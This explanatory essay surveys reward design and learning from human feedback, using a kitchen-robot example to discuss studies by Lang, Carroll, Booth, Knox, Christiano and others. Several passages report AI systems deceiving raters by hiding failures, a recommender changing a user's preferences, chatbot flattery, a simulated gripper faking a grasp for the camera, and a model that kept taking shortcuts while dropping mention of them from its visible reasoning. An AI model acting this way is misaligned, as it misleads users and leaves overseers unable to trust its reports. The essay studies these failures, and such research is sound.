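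A program that can reproduce the owner's behaviour needs only a few more lines to express any of these explanations. A realistic explanation is longer because it must describe human biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a realistic account from one in which the person wants the opposite of everything and the planner is reversed too. The two reversals cancel out, so both accounts predict the same behaviour, and they are about equally simple.

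Ratings are behaviour too, so the same problem applies to them. If people choose A over B 75 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model puts A's reward 1.1 above B's, on the assumption that people tend to choose what they think is better. If they tended to choose what they thought was worse, the same data would put A's reward 1.1 below B's. The data do not rule out this second assumption, although nobody believes it.

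Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they define what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions, and a designer could try to build them into the reward model. The result doesn't rule out learning from opinions, but somebody must first decide how to interpret them. The Bradley–Terry assumption is reasonable when people compare two kitchens, but less so when they compare two pension plans, because they make systematic mistakes about pensions.

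### Raters who see only part of what happened

A robot that hides dirty pans in a cupboard can win approval from someone standing at the door. Lang and colleagues show when training will produce this kind of behaviour. In their model, the rater sees only part of what the agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the attempt by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF then trains the agent to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the rater.

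Suppose the robot sometimes fails to get a pan clean. A clean pan in the cupboard is worth 10, a dirty pan left on the worktop is worth 0, and a dirty pan in the cupboard is worth −10. The robot can also hold up a clean pan for inspection before putting it away, which wastes time and lowers the value by 2. When the rater sees only an empty worktop, they believe with probability q that a dirty pan is in the cupboard, so they give a score of 10(1 − q) − 10q.

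| What the robot does | True value | Trusting rater, q = 0.05 | Wary rater, q = 0.3 | Suspicious rater, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a clean pan away | 10 | 9 | 4 | −2 |
| Shows a clean pan, then puts it away | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leaves a dirty pan out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hides a dirty pan | −10 | 9 | 4 | −2 |

The robot should put clean pans away quietly and leave dirty ones out. With a trusting rater, it learns to hide the dirty pans. With a suspicious rater, it leaves them out but wastes time showing the rater the clean ones. With a wary rater, it hides the dirty pans and also wastes time showing the clean ones. No value of q produces the right behaviour in both situations, because putting clean pans away quietly is the robot's best choice only if q is at most 0.1, and leaving dirty pans out is its best choice only if q is at least 0.5.

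Lang and colleagues call hiding failures "deceptive inflation" and showing off successes "overjustification". Their main theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. Under this assumption, if training settles on a policy that looks best but is not best, and the best policy does not look best, the trained policy must show at least one of these faults. In their example, a software assistant can suppress error messages after a failed installation, or fill the log with unnecessary detail after a successful one. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next.

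One remedy is to tell the learning system what the rater could see and what they probably assumed about the rest. This recovers some of the missing information, but often not all of it. If q is 0.3 and the rater scores an empty worktop at 4, the system knows only that

0.7 × (value of a clean pan put away) + 0.3 × (value of a hidden dirty pan) = 4

The true values of 10 and −10 fit this equation, but so do 1 and 11, which would make hiding a dirty pan better than washing it. In four small tests with simulated raters, standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's limited view found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, since their theory predicted that the feedback would be ambiguous. Designers would also have to know what real raters believe, which varies from person to person. In the kitchen example, it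 would be easier to pay someone to check the cupboards occasionally.

### Preferences that the agent can change

Mathewson wants reward models to keep adapting as people's preferences shift. But an agent can cause those shifts, and may earn more reward by doing so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who uses a recommender system that can show him conspiracy theories. At first he hates them, so the first one earns a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a believer, who values each further one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 after three steps, so it makes him a conspiracy theorist and keeps him that way.

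A system that respected Bob's original wishes would protect him if it started serving him before he believed in conspiracy theories. If it started afterwards, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and would even try to convert him back if he lost interest. Retraining the reward model regularly might not help either, because Bob would say each time that he wanted more of them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, and find problems with all of them:

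| Whose judgement counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Can reward the agent for changing the user |
| The user's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The user's at the start | Can lock in early opinions |
| The user's as it would have developed without the agent | Gives up on helping the user to improve on that |
| The user's at each moment, provided the agent leaves its development unchanged | May allow the agent to do almost nothing |
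| The user's immediate reaction | Can favour clickbait and makes the agent less capable |
| That of one version of the user, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose the version |
| That of every possible version, if all prefer the agent's policy to inaction | May allow only inaction |

Developers usually train chatbots by having raters compare finished answers, which is close to judging by the user's opinion at the end. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may explain why chatbots flatter people, a problem that became obvious with a 2025 update to ChatGPT.

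Byrnes considered rewarding agents only for short-term results, which would limit their ability to plan against their designers. This restriction is less reliable for stopping them from influencing users. With a shorter horizon, an agent has less time to change someone's mind and benefit from it, but it also ignores the long-term consequences. For example, clickbait gets attention immediately and loses the user's trust later, so only an agent with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it.

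The same problem affects Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme, because it relies on the user's satisfaction to correct the reward. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that the aim of satisfying expressed preferences gives no way to tell a system that respects people from one that changes what they want. Some influence is welcome, though, since a language tutor should make its student more interested in Spanish, and a therapy chatbot has to change how some people think to be useful. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a general theory of which changes are legitimate.

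### Written criteria

Another option is to write down what good behaviour involves and have a language model judge whether the agent achieved it. In a rubric-based reward, the designer lists criteria and gives each a weight. The judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share that the agent met:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

A rubric for the kitchen might give 2 points for a clear worktop, 4 for clean pans and 4 for storing food safely. It has some advantages over a set of comparisons. Anyone can read it and see why one attempt scored higher, and housemates who disagree can argue about a particular line. If they decide the worktop matters less, the designer can change its weight without collecting new comparisons. The rubric also replaces the function `kitchen_is_tidy()` with ordinary sentences, which a language model can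 apply to situations the designer did not foresee.

But choosing a reward is still a problem. The weights are a designer's guess, as they were in Dota 2, and the rubric omits whatever its author forgot. A language model that sees only a photograph is in the same position as the rater at the door. Suppose the robot clears the worktop, hides the dirty pans and puts raw chicken above the salad. A judge that could inspect the whole kitchen would give it 2 points out of 10, or a reward of 0.2, but one with only a photograph of the worktop might give full marks for everything out of view, for a reward of 1.0. An agent could also learn to exploit the judge's own mistakes.

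Some developers use general principles instead of a checklist for each task. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, then trains on the revised answers. Somebody has to decide on those principles. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) notes that a shared constitution cannot preserve every disagreement indefinitely, and asks whether the people it affects have any authority over how it is decided. A chatbot's users have no way to agree on principles comparable to a household revising its kitchen rubric together.

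### Whether preferences are the right target

All of these repairs try to measure or combine preferences more accurately. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. In their view, people form preferences from their values and reasons, and a preference alone does not show whether those reasons are good. Someone may also have no settled preference between two careers because each offers something the other cannot replace. With a single score, one career must rank higher or the two must be equal, and if they were equal, a slightly higher salary in one should decide the matter.

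Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that designers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than what they personally want. The raters' choices are therefore evidence about how well an answer meets a standard, and treating them as votes can be a serious mistake. They imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted short stories. Most would say yes, but that does not show that the chatbot should be allowed to generate them. A fairer procedure might give copyright holders a veto.

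Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, which everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate. A good general-purpose assistant, for example, would admit when it was unsure what someone wanted, help with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and refuse to harm other people. They accept that a single reward can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people will trade one value against another. They also accept that a machine can learn a standard from people's preferences.

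The best reply is that people also disagree about standards. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) notes that social and legal norms vary, and suggests that people may agree even less about some of them than about morality. If stakeholders cannot agree on what a good assistant would do, somebody again has to choose whether to combine their views by majority, average or veto. Even with an agreed standard, raters can overlook a hidden pan, and an assistant can influence what its users consider good assistance.

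Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer part of this. They want many systems with different standards, so fewer people would have to agree about each one. People can also give reasons for a standard in a way they cannot for a bare vote. This approach seems right for a kitchen robot, whose standards mainly concern one household, but it helps less with a chatbot that serves millions of people.

Their criticism changes what a designer should ask. When asked "Which kitchen do you prefer?", raters can each apply their own mix of taste, habit and concern for safety, which the reward model then has to disentangle. People with different tastes can agree on the answers to "Are the pans clean?" and "Is the raw chicken below the salad?" if they look in the cupboards and the fridge. The designer still has to decide how many points a clean pan is worth.

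## Experiments in which people or language models write rewards

Even experts often choose these numbers badly. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for a tiny task. The task was a version of the food-and-water grid from Singh, Lewis and Barto's work on evolved rewards, where a thirsty agent cannot eat. The agent's true score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry.

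### Thirty experts and four numbers

Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could train agents and revise their choices before submitting them. Booth and colleagues then worked out the best policy for each submitted reward, and counted the reward as encoding the task if that policy scored as well as the best policy for the actual goal. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed this test, but only 47 per cent did when they were in opposite corners.

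One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This is a reasonable ranking of the four situations, but the best policy for it is to stand by the water and drink forever. The reason is easiest to see with the food nine steps away. Suppose the agent is lucky and doesn't get thirsty until it has eaten ten times:

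| What the agent does for 28 steps | Steps without hunger | Return, no discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Stays by the water | 0 | 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 |
| Walks to the food, eats ten times, walks back thirsty | 10 | 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 |

Most participants (83 per cent) chose rewards by asking how good each situation was, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the failures. The participants could have avoided the problem by giving a reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, since all the available algorithms could learn from that. All but one participant used something more complicated.

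The study also checked whether participants had fitted their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, one participant's rejected reward led to 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, while the final one led to only 1,031.

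Participants had good reason to tailor their rewards to the algorithm. Booth and colleagues had said they would train an agent with the exact combination of reward and algorithm each person submitted, and they offered $10 to the ten best. Such tailoring causes trouble when other researchers reuse the reward to compare algorithms, as they do with benchmarks.

A separate computer experiment suggests how large that problem could be. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed while learning from them, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07. Some reordering is expected in that case, because the discount factor can change which policy is best. But changing only the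 learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience alters the agent's estimates, gave a tau of just 0.11.

The participants were mostly students, and all worked on one small grid with four numbers to set. Nobody tried another way of specifying the task, so the study cannot show whether ranking videos or measuring outcomes would have worked better. It also relied on an exact measure of success, which a designer in a real kitchen would not have. But trial and error is common outside the study. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent said they had used it to design their most recent reward.

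### Checking a reward against an expert's opinions

People's opinions of behaviour can help a designer who still writes the reward by hand. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. The participants watched pairs of landings and saw which one an expert preferred. Every time they changed a weight, they saw the return that each landing would now earn. Six of them also saw an alignment score. If there are no ties, it is

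score = (pairs where the reward and the expert agree − pairs where they disagree) / all pairs

If a reward agrees with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs and disagrees on the other 3, its score is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. The designer gets this score immediately, without training an agent.

Agents landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time when trained on rewards from the group with the score, and 20 per cent of the time when trained on rewards from the group without it. But the groups were very small. For the five people without the score, the standard error was also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four hardly ever did. The score also saved little work, since participants changed the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

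The score can be only as good as the choices of the expert, who was one of the researchers. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which introduced the score, warns that it could mislead designers if those choices do not reflect what the expert believes.

### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

Published rewards for autonomous driving, a much more serious task, have similar faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, and studied ten of them in depth, usually with help from the people who wrote them. Knox and colleagues applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first five is flawed, while failing any of the last three is a warning sign.

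| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include hints about how to drive, without a guarantee that they are harmless? | 13 of 19 clearly included hints; none of the 8 studied in depth discussed a guarantee |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept only reasonable risks? | None of 9 did |
| Has an agent found a loophole? | No disastrous ones, but one car stuck to the middle of the track |
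| Does it leave out something important? | All 10 did |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | No count given |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Does the paper describe the whole problem? | Only 1 of 10 did so thoroughly |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards they could test gave the car that crashed a higher return, because the reward for its progress was larger than the penalty for the collision.

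The third check asks how often a car could crash before its expected return fell below that of staying parked. If p is the chance of arriving safely, the two choices are equally good when

return for parking = p × return for arriving + (1 − p) × return for crashing

Suppose that parking earns 0, completing a 10-kilometre trip earns 10, and crashing halfway earns −90. Driving and parking then have the same expected return when p, the probability of completing the trip, is 0.9, or nine safe trips for every crash. At that rate the car covers 95 kilometres between crashes, counting the half-trip that ends in one, and any safer car earns more by driving than by parking. The designer would have to lower the return for crashing to about −1,000,000 to make parking the better choice for any car that averages less than a million kilometres between crashes.

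Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, by Knox and colleagues' estimate, would still score higher by driving than by parking. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where crashes injure nobody, but the other eight were meant for ordinary driving.

A designer might have a good reason to set a small crash penalty, because an agent that loses a million points per crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. This keeps the temporary aid to learning separate from the reward that describes what the designer wants.

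The audit covers research papers, so it doesn't show how cars on public roads were trained. The judgement that every reward left something out is also subjective, because Knox and colleagues drew up the list of concerns themselves, including fuel use, passenger comfort and obeying the law. The crash comparison is harder to dispute, and any of the designers could have made it with a few lines of arithmetic.

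### Language models that write reward code

Since 2023, researchers have handed much of this trial and error to language models. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduced BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such systems. Most of them repeat the same loop:

1. A language model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions.
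2. A program checks that the code runs.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each reward.
4. The system scores each policy, either with the benchmark's own measure of success or by showing video frames to a model that can interpret images.
5. The system keeps the best reward, and the language model revises it in light of the results.

In one round of Eureka, an early system that uses a language model to write rewards, the model wrote eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

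The BIRD researchers compared six published systems on 21 simulated robot tasks, using the language model Claude Opus 5 to write every reward. Five of the systems trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth trained only four. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines the better ones, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. The other systems' results were hard to tell apart. Of the 30 design choices the researchers tested separately, only four clearly helped, including giving the language model a summary of the results and saving the policy at the point in training where it earned the most reward.

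They then built two simple systems by adding a few such choices to an existing one, and these ranked first and second overall. The second-place system searched without access to the benchmark's score, using a model's evaluation of the video instead.

Repeated revision improved the agents but did not bring the rewards closer to those people had written for the benchmarks. On the ten robot-arm tasks, the distance shrank significantly in only one of 40 combinations of system and task, and grew in ten. Rewards closer to the human ones did not lead to better scores. This fits Singh, Lewis and Barto's finding that the best reward to learn from can differ from the designer's goal.

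### Throwing the package

Language models often write better rewards than people do, at least by the benchmarks' own measures. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Agents trained on the detailed human-written rewards that came with the tasks succeeded 74 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for Eureka's rewards and 90 per cent for those from Lee and colleagues' system, RDA. On four harder tasks for a humanoid robot, agents succeeded 8 per cent of the time with the human rewards, 42 per cent with RDA's and slightly more often with Eureka's.

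In one of the humanoid tasks, the robot had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot learned to throw the package instead. Eureka revises its rewards using only numerical feedback, which showed that the package had reached the target.

RDA also uses a model to monitor the robot. In one round, the model detected that the robot was leaning on the box with its body instead of using both hands. RDA then rewrote the code to multiply the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scored 0.9 and the right hand 0.1, the robot would get only a tenth of that reward. Over several rounds, the rating for following the instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.68 out of 1, although the robot had been delivering the box successfully since early on.

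Another language model, GPT-4.1, gave those ratings. The comparison with human designers is also somewhat unfair on this point. The human rewards came with the benchmark, and Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions for the humanoid tasks later, so the original designers could not have known to reward gentle pushing.

In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) have a language model write two rewards from instructions about how a task should be done. One guides the agent's choice of the next subtask and can depend on the previous one, and the other guides how the agent carries out the subtask. For example, a kitchen robot could learn from the first reward to wash the glasses before the greasy pans, and from the second to hold the glasses more gently.

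### How high-scoring behaviour looked to people

To find out whether good scores meant good behaviour, two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips of agents from the BIRD experiments, without knowing which system had produced each clip. They rated how fully each agent had completed its task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour was, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected the task to be done.

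The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the clips by rating or by score gives the same order.

| Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: a robot arm moves objects | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo: simple simulated bodies move or balance | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
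| Assistax: a robot helps a patient | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench: a humanoid walks or crawls | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two lowest correlations seem to have different causes. In Assistax, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, and the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the right spot. In HumanoidBench, people were stricter than the benchmark, which rewarded staying upright and moving forward even when the robot flailed. All nine policies that earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward looked unnatural to the raters. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand that earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot.

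One assistive policy scored well for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed the patient's arm with more than 3 kN of force, about the weight of a 300-kilogram object and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored badly on a separate Assistax reward meant to reflect patients' preferences, so measuring that reward could reveal a problem that a video might not show.

The correlation between the two raters was 0.83 for completion, based on only 24 pairs of ratings, and 0.54 for naturalness, based on only 17. The Assistax correlation is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.76. A few clear examples are enough to show that high scores can go with terrible behaviour, so the study is better evidence of that than of how often it happens.

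### Asking about goals before any training

All of these systems have to train agents to find out what a reward does, which would be slow and dangerous outside a simulator. In September 2026, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* proposed drawing out a person's objectives first. One language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might care about, discard whatever the agent's sensors cannot measure, and write code for the rest. For pandemic restrictions, the objectives might include how many people are critically ill and how strict the rules are.

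The method then generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes, and the user chooses the better one in each pair. Suppose a kitchen robot's reward depends only on pans washed and plates broken. If its owner prefers 10 clean pans and no broken plates to 14 clean pans and one broken plate, keeping a plate intact must be worth more than washing 4 pans. If the owner also prefers 20 clean pans and one broken plate to 10 clean pans and no broken plates, it must be worth less than washing 10. Further questions can narrow this range without the robot breaking any plates.

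In tests on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, the question-asking method usually came closer to a known target reward than a language model that wrote the reward directly. The tests measured closeness with the same kind of alignment score as the Lunar Lander study. When both methods started from a realistic description of the goal, the question-asking method scored 0.85 on an insulin reward that put health first, and direct writing scored 0.27. Direct writing did no better with a description based on the target reward's code, scoring 0.21. On one of the traffic rewards, the question-asking method did worse than direct writing.

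No human stakeholders took part. Language models played the stakeholders in the discussions, and the comparison questions were answered either by a language model or by applying the target reward. Some tests used 1,000 comparisons, which would take a person more than eight hours at 30 seconds each. People may also struggle to judge imaginary outcomes, some of which could be physically impossible.

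In this approach, people give their opinions before the agent acts, the reverse of Mathewson's order. This is much safer, but people can compare only the outcomes on the list.

### Cheaper code and the same blind spots

Participants in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four rewards each. The main BIRD experiments trained roughly 50,000 policies, nearly all on rewards that a language model had just written. People cannot watch that many policies, so they may be tempted to automate the judging as well.

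*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that the model that judged the videos was about as accurate as the human raters on policies with low benchmark scores. On high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human ratings differed by about 0.23. A search that relies on such a judge therefore gets less reliable guidance as its agents improve. The model also rated some clips in which the camera angle hid the part that mattered, and the researchers discovered this only when they watched the clips themselves.

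Better information would help both kinds of judge. For example, the researchers recommend giving a model the robot's speed if the task is about speed. A judge with a force reading could have rejected the policy that crushed the patient's arm. But someone would first have had to realise that force mattered and, outside a simulator, fit a sensor to measure it.

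## Experiments in which people watch agents and respond

Mathewson wants people to react to what an agent actually does. For example, a person watching a robot work can press one button for "good" and another for "bad". Researchers were testing ways to learn from such reactions long before language models could write rewards.

### Predicting the watcher's approval

In 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a TAMER agent starts learning without a pre-coded reward function. The agent learns to predict how the person watching it will react to each available action, and takes the action with the most positive predicted reaction.

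*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) sets out the learning rule, in which a reaction counts as 1, 0 or −1. If H is the watcher's reaction to action a in situation s, and Ĥ(s, a) is the reaction the agent predicted, the error is

δ = H − Ĥ(s, a)

and training adjusts the predictions to make such errors smaller. If the agent predicted 0.2 and the watcher gave 1, the error is 0.8, so the agent will expect more approval for that action next time.

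The agent also has to work out which action the watcher was responding to, because people take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. A robot that decides every 33 milliseconds makes about 18 decisions in that 0.6-second window. TAMER divides the credit among recent actions according to how likely each one is to have caused the reaction.

The original TAMER sets the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent considers only the next reaction. This prevents it from repeating a cycle of actions to accumulate approval. Suppose the owner of a kitchen robot gives 1 when it picks up a dirty plate, 1 when it puts the plate in the sink, and −0.5 when it puts the plate back on the table. An agent with γ close to 1 could repeatedly pick up the same plate and put it back, gaining 0.5 each time. With γ at 0, a robot holding a plate puts it in the sink, because 1 is higher than the −0.5 for the table.

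An agent that considers only the next reaction relies on the watcher to plan ahead. The owner approves of the robot's first step towards the sink because the owner expects the plate to end up there. In Silver and Sutton's terms, this approval is a prejudgement, and the robot will not learn a better route if the owner fails to recognise it as better.

### Feedback that depends on past performance

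TAMER assumes that a watcher reacts to the same action in the same way throughout training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption by asking online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. After every step, the worker gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous praise).

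The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. Some workers saw it walk straight across the green squares in the first two rounds. Others saw it avoid them by a long detour, and a third group saw it take the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour, so all the workers were judging the same first step:

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
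|---|---|---|
| Bad: crosses the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright: takes the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: takes the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers tended to praise the step if the dog had been bad before and to punish it otherwise. A fixed reward function gives one number to an action in a given situation, so it cannot represent both the praise and the punishment.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people judge an action against the agent's usual performance. Reinforcement learning already has a name for this quantity, the advantage:

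A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows that policy from the start. Suppose that leaving a dirty mug on the table is worth 0, stacking it by the sink is worth 4, and washing it is worth 10. A watcher who reported the advantage exactly would give this feedback:

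| The robot's habit | Value of the habit | Feedback for stacking | Feedback for washing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves the mug | 0 | +4 | +10 |
| Stacks it half the time, washes it half the time | 7 | −3 | +3 |
| Always washes it | 10 | −6 | 0 |

Stacking the mug is worth 4 throughout, but the watcher first praises it and later criticises it. The watcher also gradually stops praising washing as the robot masters it. An algorithm that treated these reactions as measurements of a fixed reward would lower its estimate of the value of washing to zero.

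The dog study only partly fits this account. Workers who had already seen the detour twice were judging unchanged behaviour, so their average should have been near zero, but they gave the lowest scores. The study is stronger evidence that feedback depends on past performance than it is for any exact formula for that dependence.

### Changing the policy directly

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) around the idea of advantage. It uses feedback to change the policy directly, without first building a model of the reward. If f is the feedback, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, and θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, the change is

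Δθ = α · f · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

The gradient ∇π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. If the trainer does nothing, f is 0 and the policy stays the same, so the trainer can stop praising a habit once the robot has learned it.

One of the researchers then used the buttons of a games controller to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, including following a pink ball and going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. Most feedback applied only to the last moments of the robot's behaviour, and the influence of this feedback halved about every 0.45 seconds into the past. The influence of a special reward of 4 halved only about every four minutes, so the trainer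 could use it to reward a whole sequence of actions at once.

TAMER learned three of the five behaviours but tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer gave many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. To see why, suppose the robot had predicted a reward of 6 for staying and 4 for driving. A reward of only 1 might lower its prediction for staying to 3.5, below its prediction for driving. COACH avoids this because any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

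The robot experiments are a demonstration by an expert trainer, who was also on the team that hand-designed the robot's visual features. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that COACH can settle on poor behaviour even when the trainer reports advantages. They proved that a modified version converges for three kinds of feedback, which helps when the agent does not know which kind its trainer is giving.

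### Nine hundred comparisons for a backflip

Showing a watcher two attempts side by side avoids some of this trouble, since the watcher can judge each against the other instead of against the agent's usual standard. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used comparisons to train agents on much harder tasks than earlier work with human feedback had attempted. Three processes run at the same time:

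1. The agent acts in a simulator and learns to maximise the reward that a reward model predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. Training fits the reward model to all the choices so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10 per cent of the time. They also trained several reward models at once and asked people about the clips on which these models disagreed most. This way of choosing questions was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random.

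The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The clips in those comparisons add up to roughly 45 minutes, so the person saw only about 1 per cent of what the robot did. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip. The function rewarded backward rotation, with a larger reward when the robot was higher off the ground. It produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one than the comparisons did.

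That comparison was made under favourable conditions, because the researchers themselves judged the backflip clips. For the standard benchmarks they mostly hired contractors, who read a task description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons generally performed almost as well as agents trained on the benchmark's own reward, although each human result came from a single run. Training one Atari agent cost about $36 in human labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 in computing.

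People's feedback was sometimes a more useful reward than the game's score. In Enduro, a racing game that awards points for overtaking, an agent exploring at random rarely passes another car. The contractors also rewarded the agent for getting closer to one, and it did better than a similarly trained agent that learned from the game's score. In Q*bert, however, the agent never learned to finish the first level from human feedback, perhaps because the clips were confusing and a second of play was too short to show whether a move was clever.

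When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model was trained only on the behaviour of agents that had barely begun to learn. One agent trained with such a reward model learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, and kept the ball going back and forth almost endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training let people correct the reward model when the agent started doing something new. This is good evidence for Mathewson's recommendation that people keep watching while the agent learns, although these experiments took place in a simulator.

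### Looking good to the watcher

A simulated robot in the same project was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it placed its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and the people judging the clips approved. Once somebody noticed, OpenAI's researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth. A second camera or a touch sensor might also have worked.

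Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people watching can sometimes see that a model is about to take a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. But in one of Google's training runs, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning too. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The proportion of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

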